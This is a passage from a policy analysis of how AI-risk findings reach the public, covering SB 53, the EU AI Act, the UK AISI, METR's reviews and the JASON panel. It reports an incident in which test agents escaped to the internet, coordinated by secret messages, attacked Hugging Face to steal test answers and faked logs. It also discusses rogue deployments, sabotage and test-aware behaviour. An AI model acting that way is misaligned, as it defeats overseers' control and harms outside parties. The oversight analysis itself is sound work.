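These thresholds are high, so the count in the first report could easily be zero. That could mean that nothing serious happened, that serious things happened but fell below the thresholds, or that developers failed to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Readers won't be able to tell from the total which explanation is right unless the office also explains how it checked.

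If the count is one or two, anonymity becomes hard to protect. There are only a few large frontier developers, so a useful description of an incident may be enough to identify the company. The office will then be under pressure to describe the incident too vaguely to be useful.

Other states have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's law with those of New York and Illinois. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also combines published safety plans with incident reports to the state. The main difference in disclosure is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally allows 15 days and requires a report within 24 hours only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York also set up an office to oversee developers and publish annual reports. Faster reporting helps officials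 respond, but it doesn't by itself tell the public more.

### The European Union's unredacted model reports

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Most of the leading American developers signed its safety and security chapter, but Meta refused.

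A developer that signed must send a model report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, by the time it puts the model on the European market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. It also includes the evaluations and their results, random samples of inputs and outputs so that officials can interpret the results themselves, and any reports by outside evaluators. The AI Office gets the report unredacted unless a national security law requires the developer to remove something.

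This is a much better position than California's, because an official who has the test results as well as the company's summary can check whether the summary is accurate, not just whether it sounds reasonable.

The public gets less information than the regulator, and in one way less than the public in California. Developers must publish a summary of the model report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the developer may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The developer doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe as, or safer than, one it has already assessed. California requires large developers to publish a summary for every new frontier model.

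The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer for giving it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a request. There is no equivalent fine specifically for misleading the public, though a bad summary might count as evidence that a developer isn't following the code. Outsiders depend on the AI Office to notice when a public summary is more reassuring than the report behind it. The AI Office has what it needs to compare the two, but the code doesn't require it to do so or to publish what it finds.

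### What the UK AI Security Institute chooses to publish

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models, some before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. It isn't a regulator and can't block a release. It gives its findings to the developer, which decides how to respond.

When the institute set out its approach in 2024, it said it would publish only selected results, withhold proprietary, sensitive and national security information, and keep the details of its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests. It has since published a good deal, including testing software, research papers and results for named models. The institute writes its own reports, but developers choose the wording when they describe its findings in the documents they release with their models.

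One example is the institute's April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The institute simulated a 32-step attack on a company network, and the model completed all the steps in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. This is about as good as a public summary gets, because readers learn which model the institute tested, what the model did, how often it succeeded and what the test left out. They can understand all of this without instructions for the attack.

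The institute hasn't always been so specific. In May 2024 it published results for five models under the pseudonyms Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Readers learned something about the general state of the technology but couldn't tell whether a worrying result applied to a product they used.

The institute doesn't have to publish its next result, and it could stop publishing, as its American counterpart did. Outsiders can't tell how the results it publishes compare with those it withholds. The British arrangement is currently more open than California's, but it has less protection against a minister or developer who would prefer that results stay unpublished.

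### Who controls the public version

| Arrangement | Who sees the full finding | What the public gets | Who controls the wording | What happens if the summary misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: release of a new model | Developer | Summary of risk assessments and results | Developer | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| California: internal use | Developer; the state sees a summary | Nothing | Developer | Same penalty, if the attorney general finds out |
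| California: critical safety incidents | Developer; the state sees a short report | Anonymised annual information | Office of Emergency Services | Penalty for a developer's false report, but none for a misleading annual report |
| European Union: model report | Developer and AI Office | Summary, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Developer | Possible enforcement under the AI Act; specific fines only for misleading the Commission |
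| UK AI Security Institute | Institute, which shares findings with the developer | Selected results | Institute | No specific penalty; ministers answer to Parliament |

### The case that never reached the summary

Aggregated summaries can hide the one case that matters. "Twelve incidents" looks the same whether all twelve were minor or one was nearly a disaster. A California case from the summer of 2026 suggests the problem is worse, because the incident didn't qualify to be included in the total.

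AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they were leaving one another secret messages, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later said the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company.

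Faking logs sounds a lot like the last item on the Act's list, deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring. But such deception counts only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer is the first to judge that. If Snow's reading is right, the first annual report could leave out the best-known AI safety incident of the year and still be accurate. The European code would probably have handled this better, since its reporting rules expressly include serious cybersecurity breaches.

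Defenders of SB 53 can reply that the law doesn't rely on summaries alone. A large developer risks a penalty if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The ban on false statements isn't limited to public statements, so it should cover the confidential summaries too. Any employee who knows the truth could also expose a company that lies.

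The penalties are small, though. The maximum of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company that counts as large. Only the attorney general can sue, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith is exempt even if it's wrong. A developer can also avoid lying by writing something vague, because the Act sets no standards for the disclosures, and omissions that the Act permits aren't violations.

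Enforcement also depends on someone finding out about violations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with many contributors, describes the Act as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It says California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. Some contributors have since joined the parties involved, with one at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic and an adviser at OpenAI. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, says enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions.

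Legislators considered a stronger check. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of the bill required yearly independent audits from 2030, with a high-level summary for the attorney general. Legislators dropped the audits before passing the bill. The public couldn't have requested the summaries, but the attorney general would have had more than suspicion to act on.

The whistleblower rules are stronger in some ways. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern. But these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An earlier draft covered employees in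 general, and *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that narrowed it. Other staff can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report a violation. That may not help an engineer who sees something dangerous but legal, just as the Act's reporting rule apparently did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

The protected channels also lead to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company, not to journalists. A whistleblower can therefore correct the state's information while the public remains misinformed. The attorney general's annual report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information about these disclosures, so the public will again get only a summary.

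Events after the Hugging Face attack give the defenders some support. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, and cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. So a company that gives false assurances about safety may face more than SB 53's penalties.

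But the lawsuit also suggests that officials knew little. California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He says it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even an official with subpoena power struggled to learn about the individual cases. The count of more than 80 came out through a lawsuit, though an annual report could publish such a figure without helping an attacker.

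In September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for advice on widening the definition of a reportable incident to include more losses of control, and on having independent organisations verify companies' filings (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). The resulting recommendations include wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing, but they aren't law yet (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

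A wider definition would add incidents like the Hugging Face attack to the annual total, but readers might still not learn about them from that number. A short account of each serious incident, published once the developer has fixed the flaw, would be more useful than a count. It could leave out the technical details and still cover what the model did, how long the developer took to notice and whether anyone outside the company had checked its explanation.

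## Private reviewers who read a company's unredacted safety report

Some AI companies let an outside organisation read the parts of their safety reports that they withhold from the public. The best-documented example is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. METR has no legal powers, and the company, rather than the state, clears its staff to review the material. The company gives METR the full text and some internal evidence under a nondisclosure agreement. METR then publishes an opinion on the company's argument and, usually, on the redacted passages.

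### Vouching for text that nobody else can read

A reader who comes across a blacked-out passage has several things to worry about. The company may have cut more than it marked, given a false reason for the cut, or removed the one fact that undermines its conclusion. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked METR to judge its redactions by four criteria:

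- **Scope:** what kind of material the company removed, and how much
- **Justification:** whether the reviewer agrees with the reasons the company gave in public
- **Balance:** whether the cuts are a reasonable compromise between the company's interests and the public's
- **Materiality:** whether any missing passage affects a point on which the reviewer disagrees with the company.

Materiality probably matters most to readers. If the hidden text doesn't affect the argument, they can judge the argument from the public version.

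METR found that the redactions were small and that Anthropic had marked all of them. They covered technical details such as how Anthropic filters its training data and how its models differ from one generation to the next. METR thought that publishing any of this would have done little for transparency or safety, and might have done harm. The only group of redactions that mattered to METR's own assessment covered evidence that newer models weren't dramatically more capable than older ones. METR agreed that the details should stay secret but asked for a summary, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

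This is better than the Californian arrangement, where nobody outside the company has to check the redactions. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, praised the scheme as a way to publish risk reports without leaking secrets. It also said that METR's staff interviews helped address the fear that developers lie about their safety tests. That seems too generous, because METR had permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers but managed only one interview before publishing. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a company that wanted to lie could probably get past one interview.

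### What the first two reviews changed

The 2025 report was about sabotage risk, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low for its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR saw the full report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's danger thresholds. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions that its opinion would depend on.

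The best evidence that METR's review was more than a formality is a correction it prompted. Anthropic first indicated to METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to write reasoning that looks more innocent than it is. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

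METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that it would have noticed bad tendencies in the model, partly because models can behave differently when they recognise a test. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant objections and 17 minor ones. The published review listed only three significant objections and nine minor ones, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with the others.

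In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers five redacted passages, four of which Anthropic had labelled as intellectual property and one as a public safety matter. METR accepted all five on balance, but said one of the four was commercially sensitive and contained no intellectual property. It also thought Anthropic could publish part of one passage with little downside. These objections are small, but they show that METR assessed the redactions rather than simply approving them.

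METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its two major objections were that Anthropic hadn't examined how much the model's awareness of being tested affected the results, and that Anthropic had little evidence of what the model couldn't do. METR also said it was more confident because people had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which means the review came too late to inform the decision to release it.

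Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some answers led METR to drop or soften an objection. METR labelled these cases, so readers know where they are relying on its word. METR's public review also included facts that weren't in Anthropic's report. For example, an automated check of the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, and one set of sabotage experiments had methodological problems.

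Anthropic revised the report in response, and METR removed two significant objections and six minor ones from an updated review. METR (2026) published both reviews and recommended the one of the original report, which lets readers see what needed fixing.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR's next review was more critical. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and development, and that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was therefore very low. Its main evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees on whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher.

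For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, details of its follow-up with participants, an internal review, and some results from its monitoring for faster AI progress. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on any redactions, though the risk report relied heavily on private evidence. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out, but said the public summaries generally matched what it had seen.

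METR had good reasons to distrust the survey once it saw the questions. The lowest probability that employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought there was a 40% chance gave the same answer as someone who thought there was none. Anthropic had also introduced one table of questions as covering abilities "we don't expect to see", and it followed up with the five employees who at first gave more worrying answers.

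Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15. METR had missed this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed their answers. Reviewers can repeat a company's mistakes, and METR found this one only after Anthropic gave it more detail about the survey.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. Readers who looked only at the verdict would have missed how weak METR thought the company's case was. METR expected Anthropic to correct the count, and removed one significant objection and one minor one from its updated review.

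### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also had an outside review, at least of its section on automated R&D. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

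METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

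The public wording was truthful, since Anthropic's best estimate was below two, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was about it. Only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission, and the public didn't learn of it until November.

### Reviewing four companies at once

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assessed the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what its models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. California's regulators get much less information about such models.

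The companies and METR negotiated what to disclose. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. Companies could redact their information or have METR anonymize it. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were omitted without a note.

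None of the companies had a right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR says this gave it more editorial independence than it had in its earlier work with companies, but it also says it was reluctant to challenge redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor very relevant. It says its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced such decisions. A reader commented beneath the summary that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company depends on the evaluation.

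METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The agents couldn't have made these deployments very robust, though METR expected that to change within months. Four companies let an outsider publish this worrying conclusion, which suggests that the process wasn't a whitewash. But without comparisons between the companies, readers can't tell which has the most to fix. The British institute's colour-coded results had the same drawback.

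### Access by invitation

Reviewers depend on what the company decides to show them. In 2025 METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the effective computing power used to train its models. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited their investigation to events between 7 and 13 July.

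Three researchers worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, and the two organisations published a 91-page analysis, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The week the researchers studied included many of the key events, but they couldn't say how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents at other times.

METR wants much more access for investigations like this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* says researchers need, among other things, to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

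In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published in October, Anthropic said it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". It argued that evaluators should study the safety information it can't publish, and then publish their evidence and conclusions. By then METR was well into an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that even in that study, METR didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Technology that gives auditors secure access may eventually make companies less reluctant to grant it.

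### The company's right to edit

Reviewers have to accept confidentiality to get access. In *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR describes telling staff not to comment on AI labs on the basis of non-public information. It even treats confirming that it *doesn't* have access to something as a possible slip, because people could work out what it does have access to. These rules are sensible for an organisation that holds several rivals' secrets. But they mean that the public can't infer anything from METR's silence about a model, and that a researcher who notices a problem outside the agreed topic can't just mention it in public.

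Companies also had some control over what METR published:

| METR publication | What companies could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage review, October 2025 | Review the text before publication | Anthropic made no changes |
| Sabotage review, March 2026 | Redact or veto | METR reworded one minor objection |
| Automated R&D review, May 2026 | Redact or veto | Anthropic made no redactions |
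| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Redact their own information or leave silently, but not veto the report | METR left out some supporting details |
| Research speed assessment, November 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence |

A veto can influence a reviewer even if the company never uses it. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so people would have asked why if a review had never appeared. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies redact but not veto.

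Companies' option to leave the Frontier Risk Report without public notice is harder to defend. A company could have withdrawn after seeing a draft of its private report, and the public might never have known it had taken part. Nothing suggests that this happened, but readers can't rule it out, and the companies with the worst results would have had the strongest reason to leave.

The November assessment shows how deeper access can leave the public with less to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is believable, given the subject. METR was still free to publish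 its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

But METR, which had vouched for the redactions in Anthropic's report in 2025, was now vouching for the redactions in its own. No third party has publicly vouched for those. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same files might have reached a different conclusion.

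Even some people at METR are uneasy about relying on this kind of judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, has argued in a personal capacity that developers can't have proper safety standards if those standards rest on opaque judgement. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but a reviewer of AI risk has to decide what the evidence means as well as whether it's accurate, so the public has to trust the reviewer more.

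### Money, staff and the shortage of reviewers

METR runs mainly on donations. It says it hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. The companies do give it a lot of free access to their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 11-week study but used free tokens, mostly to analyse data. Free tokens are a weaker tie than a fee, though some of METR's work would be harder if companies withdrew them.

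Staff ties to the companies are harder to avoid. Elizabeth Barnes, who heads METR, writes that it has to compete with frontier labs for the people it needs to hire. Reviewers may therefore have friends at the companies they review, or hope to work there one day. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and says it will disclose any conflict it can't remove, but this helps more with shareholdings than with friendships.

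Few people can do this work. The 11-week study needed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to examine one question at one company, and METR lists fewer than 30 technical staff. Ryan Greenblatt investigated the Hugging Face attack as Redwood's chief scientist, and METR now lists him among its staff. METR also receives funding from Britain's AI Security Institute and advises the European AI Office. If several overseers depend on the same small group of experts, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

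Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. More reviewers would help, but a company that can choose among several could favour the least demanding one.

### Companies that don't ask

METR's reviews all began with a company's consent. Even under California's SB 53, a large developer can report that no outside evaluator took part. Anthropic says companies have pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. A pledge makes refusal more embarrassing, but the company still chooses the evaluator and negotiates the terms.

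Even a company that asks for a review can limit its scope. METR's review of the August report covered only automated R&D. A company could get a good review of its strongest section and let readers assume that the reviewer had approved the whole report.

### How much trust a conclusion requires

"Independently reviewed" can mean anything from reading a few documents to working inside a company for months. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish these reviews. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems, in which auditors still have to rely on much of what the company tells them. At higher levels, auditors get more access and need to trust the company less, up to Level 4, which is continuous checking that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. The paper recommends Level 1 as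 a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

METR's early reviews were probably closest to Level 1. The November assessment involved much deeper access, but METR still relied on Anthropic to provide the evidence honestly. Publishing a review's level would let readers know this without revealing any secrets. Readers would learn less about whether the auditors were competent or wanted to please the company, so the public would still need evidence about both.

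The computer security researcher Thorsten Holz complained in *Science* in August 2026 that outsiders could not have discovered or verified the incidents that AI labs had disclosed. One reply is that reviewers with access reduce this problem, as METR and Redwood did when they published their own account of the Hugging Face attack.

This helps more with verifying known incidents than with discovering new ones, because OpenAI invited the reviewers in after the attack and chose the dates. Reviewers who already work inside a company have a better chance of finding an incident that it hasn't disclosed. METR studied incidents that weren't public for the Frontier Risk Report, but according to its *Progress Report* (2026), it learned of them because the companies reported them privately.

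## JASON: independent scientists with security clearances

METR sees inside an AI company only when the company invites it. JASON, a group of academics with security clearances, has checked technical claims about weapons and intelligence for American government agencies since 1960. It also needs an invitation, and it can't publish whatever it likes. But its record is much longer than METR's, so it's possible to see when the public learned what the reviewers had said and whether anyone could check it.

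### How JASON works

About 20 physicists, mostly theorists, founded JASON after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. The name comes from the Greek myth and isn't an acronym. *JASON past, present, and future* (Finkbeiner, 2011) describes a group of 30 to 40 scientists, half of them physicists, who meet for six weeks every summer in La Jolla, California. Five to ten government agencies send them questions. The questions have to be specific enough to answer with equations and scientific argument, and JASON doesn't advise on policy.

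JASON's members think they are most useful on classified science. Other scientists can't review such work before publication, and the small government teams that do it can lose touch with reality. One official told Finkbeiner that giving JASON an unworkable technology is "like throwing raw meat to a lion". For example, the Pentagon wanted an electric rail gun for the army. JASON found that the gun would outperform ordinary artillery but that shrinking it to fit on a tank would require too many unlikely breakthroughs, and the Pentagon cancelled the project.

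JASON's managers choose its new members, who can stay for as long as they like unless the managers ask them to leave. The Pentagon picks most of its other scientific advisers, often from the defence industry. The National Academy of Sciences also chooses its own members, but it prefers unclassified work and can take years to finish a report.

JASON's funding goes through MITRE, a nonprofit corporation that works for the government. *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* (Aftergood, 2019) explains that MITRE held a general contract with the Pentagon that any agency could use to order a study. The agency that orders a study owns the report, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program*. Finkbeiner estimates that half to three-quarters of the studies are classified.

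Agencies sometimes withhold unclassified JASON reports too. The Agriculture Department refused to release a 2016 report on new ways to evaluate crop production, saying it was part of the department's internal deliberations. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, reported in 2019 that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had withheld an unclassified report called "Counterspace", citing the same reason and arms export rules.

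### The barrier in Vietnam

In the summer of 1966 JASON members told the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that bombing North Vietnam was doing little to stop soldiers and supplies from reaching the south. They proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors, with aircraft attacking whatever the sensors detected. The military built a version of it.

McNamara announced the barrier in September 1967, but the public didn't learn of JASON's part in it until 1971, when newspapers published the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the war. Aftergood (2006) writes in *The Secret History of the JASONs* that the leak brought the group its first public attention, which was unwelcome. In 1972 protesters occupied the physics building at Columbia University, where several members worked, and others disrupted members' lectures in Europe.

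The leak let outsiders compare JASON's private view of the bombing with officials' public statements, and the comparison favored the scientists. The protesters, however, mainly objected to professors secretly helping to fight the war. Showing that the science was sound could demonstrate JASON's trustworthiness, which is its strength, but could not answer an objection about legitimacy.

Another Vietnam study stayed secret much longer, until the government declassified it in 2002. POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, an article from a government watchdog group, describes how talk of using nuclear weapons in the war alarmed some members in 1967, and they wrote a secret report against the idea. Seymour Deitchman, who worked for decades at a defence research institute, said that as far as he knew the talk stopped after the report. Readers can now judge the report's argument, but the claim that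 it changed minds rests largely on recollections like his.

### The 1995 study of nuclear testing

JASON contributed much more to public debate in 1995, when the United States was deciding what kind of nuclear test ban it would accept. The Energy Department asked whether small test explosions would help keep existing warheads reliable. Drell, Cornwall and colleagues (1995) concluded in *Nuclear Testing* that the country could have high confidence in its warheads and that a permanent ban was consistent with keeping them. Their answer was conditional on the government funding a serious maintenance programme and being ready to leave the treaty if an unexpected problem arose.

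Outsiders could follow much of the reasoning. Supporters of small tests wanted explosions of up to about 500 tons, big enough to show whether a warhead's first stage had started to ignite properly. The summary pointed out that a few years of such tests would reveal little about warheads rebuilt later by different methods, so the tests would have to continue indefinitely and there would no longer be a ban. A reader can check that step without a clearance. The summary also listed its assumptions, such as that the United States wouldn't develop new warhead designs.

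Readers of the summary had to take other steps on trust. The authors judged that every type of warhead had an adequate performance margin, which is the gap between the smallest yield designers expect from the first stage and the smallest the weapon needs. The summary contained no figures for these margins.

The summary came out quickly only because of a dispute in the Senate, according to Garwin (1995), who helped write it and describes its release in *The Maintenance of Nuclear Weapon Stockpiles Without Nuclear Explosion Testing*. The four-page text was unclassified, but the Energy Department owned it and hadn't cleared it for release. On 4 August a senator read out an excerpt, which Garwin says was out of context, to support spending $50 million on very small nuclear tests. The department then gave the full text to another senator, which made it public. A week later President Bill Clinton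 announced that he would seek a ban on all test explosions.

The summary named its 14 authors, four of whom had spent long careers in the nuclear weapons laboratories. Naming them let critics question individual members. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained in *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?* that the study's chairman, Sidney Drell, had reversed his earlier position for unclear reasons. Anti-nuclear campaigners had already attacked him too. Mello (1995), in *Ask Few Questions, Get Few Answers*, a review of an earlier JASON study, argued that the group wasn't independent because Drell and many other members had close ties to the Energy Department.

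Neither complaint shows that the 1995 conclusions were wrong. Corden records that the National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the technical issues around the test ban, in 2002 and 2012. Both reviews broadly agreed that the United States could maintain its warheads without test explosions if it paid for the necessary work.

### The plutonium summary with nothing in it

A nuclear warhead has a plutonium shell at its core, called a pit, which radioactive decay slowly damages. The rate of damage matters because the United States is planning factories to make new pits, at a cost of more than $30 billion. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that looks after the warheads, has often cited ageing as a reason to build them.

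JASON has reported three times on how plutonium pits age. In 2006 it concluded that pits in most types of warhead would last at least 100 years. A Senate committee later asked for a new assessment. The subject was too broad to cover in one summer, so JASON first wrote a short letter in 2019, which called for pit production to resume "expeditiously". Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, notes that this letter became part of the justification for the pit factories. Congress then commissioned a full study, which JASON finished in March 2026.

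The first two reports had public summaries. When the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, requested the third summary, the NNSA sent JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026) with "Unclassified" in the title and every finding blacked out. The agency cited Exemption 5, which covers internal deliberations and which officials also used to withhold the draft order on AI security. The group published the redacted summary on 15 July. The public comment period on pit production was due to end the next day, according to Coghlan's *Plaintiffs Demand Release of Critical Documents and Extension of Public Comment Period* (2026).

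In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026), the physicist Dylan Spaulding asked whether the agency was suppressing science that contradicted its programme. The NNSA released the text on 7 August but withheld the full report.

JASON found that the plutonium "appears to be aging slowly" and that the problems seen so far don't call present weapons performance into question, but it also told the NNSA to establish production capabilities that might be needed later. The NNSA and opponents of the factories could each find support in the report. Fretwell's *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released as greens fight plans* (2026) quotes an opponent as saying that the ageing excuse "doesn't really hold water", though the agency disagreed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale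 for Nuclear Core Production* (2026) cites the findings in support of the group's own view and doesn't mention the production recommendation.

The opponents are right that the summary gives little support for replacing pits urgently because of their age, but it doesn't show that the factories are unnecessary. Outsiders can't take the argument much further, because in 2026 they have only the word "slowly", whereas in 2006 they had a figure of 100 years to compare with other research.

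### Crickets in Havana

Starting in 2016, American diplomats in Cuba reported hearing strange noises and then suffering pain, vertigo and trouble concentrating. The State Department asked JASON to investigate, and the group finished a secret report in November 2018. BuzzFeed News obtained a declassified version through a freedom of information request and published the report's findings in 2021.

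JASON concluded that no plausible single source of energy could have produced both the recorded sounds and the medical effects. It identified the Indies short-tailed cricket as the most likely source of the sounds. Outsiders could test the cricket finding because a recording of the noise had been public since 2017. Two biologists had compared the recording with the cricket's call and reached the same conclusion in a 2019 study, and Business Insider (2021) noted the match.

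Identifying the noise doesn't explain the illnesses. The Nation's *The Secrets of the So-Called “Havana Syndrome”* criticised headlines that treated the report as having ruled out an attack, and said 80% of the report's 98 pages were unreadable. A heavily redacted report can mislead people who fill the gaps with what they already believe.

The secrecy also kept the report from other experts. A National Academies panel working for the State Department concluded in 2020 that microwaves were the most plausible cause of the symptoms. Nobody had given the panel JASON's report, according to the BuzzFeed News story quoted in Hot Air's *State Dep't report says microwaves didn't cause "Havana syndrome"* (2021). The panel might have disagreed with JASON anyway, but it would have had to address JASON's argument. The department could have shared the report with the panel without telling the public anything.

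### Two attempts to control or end it

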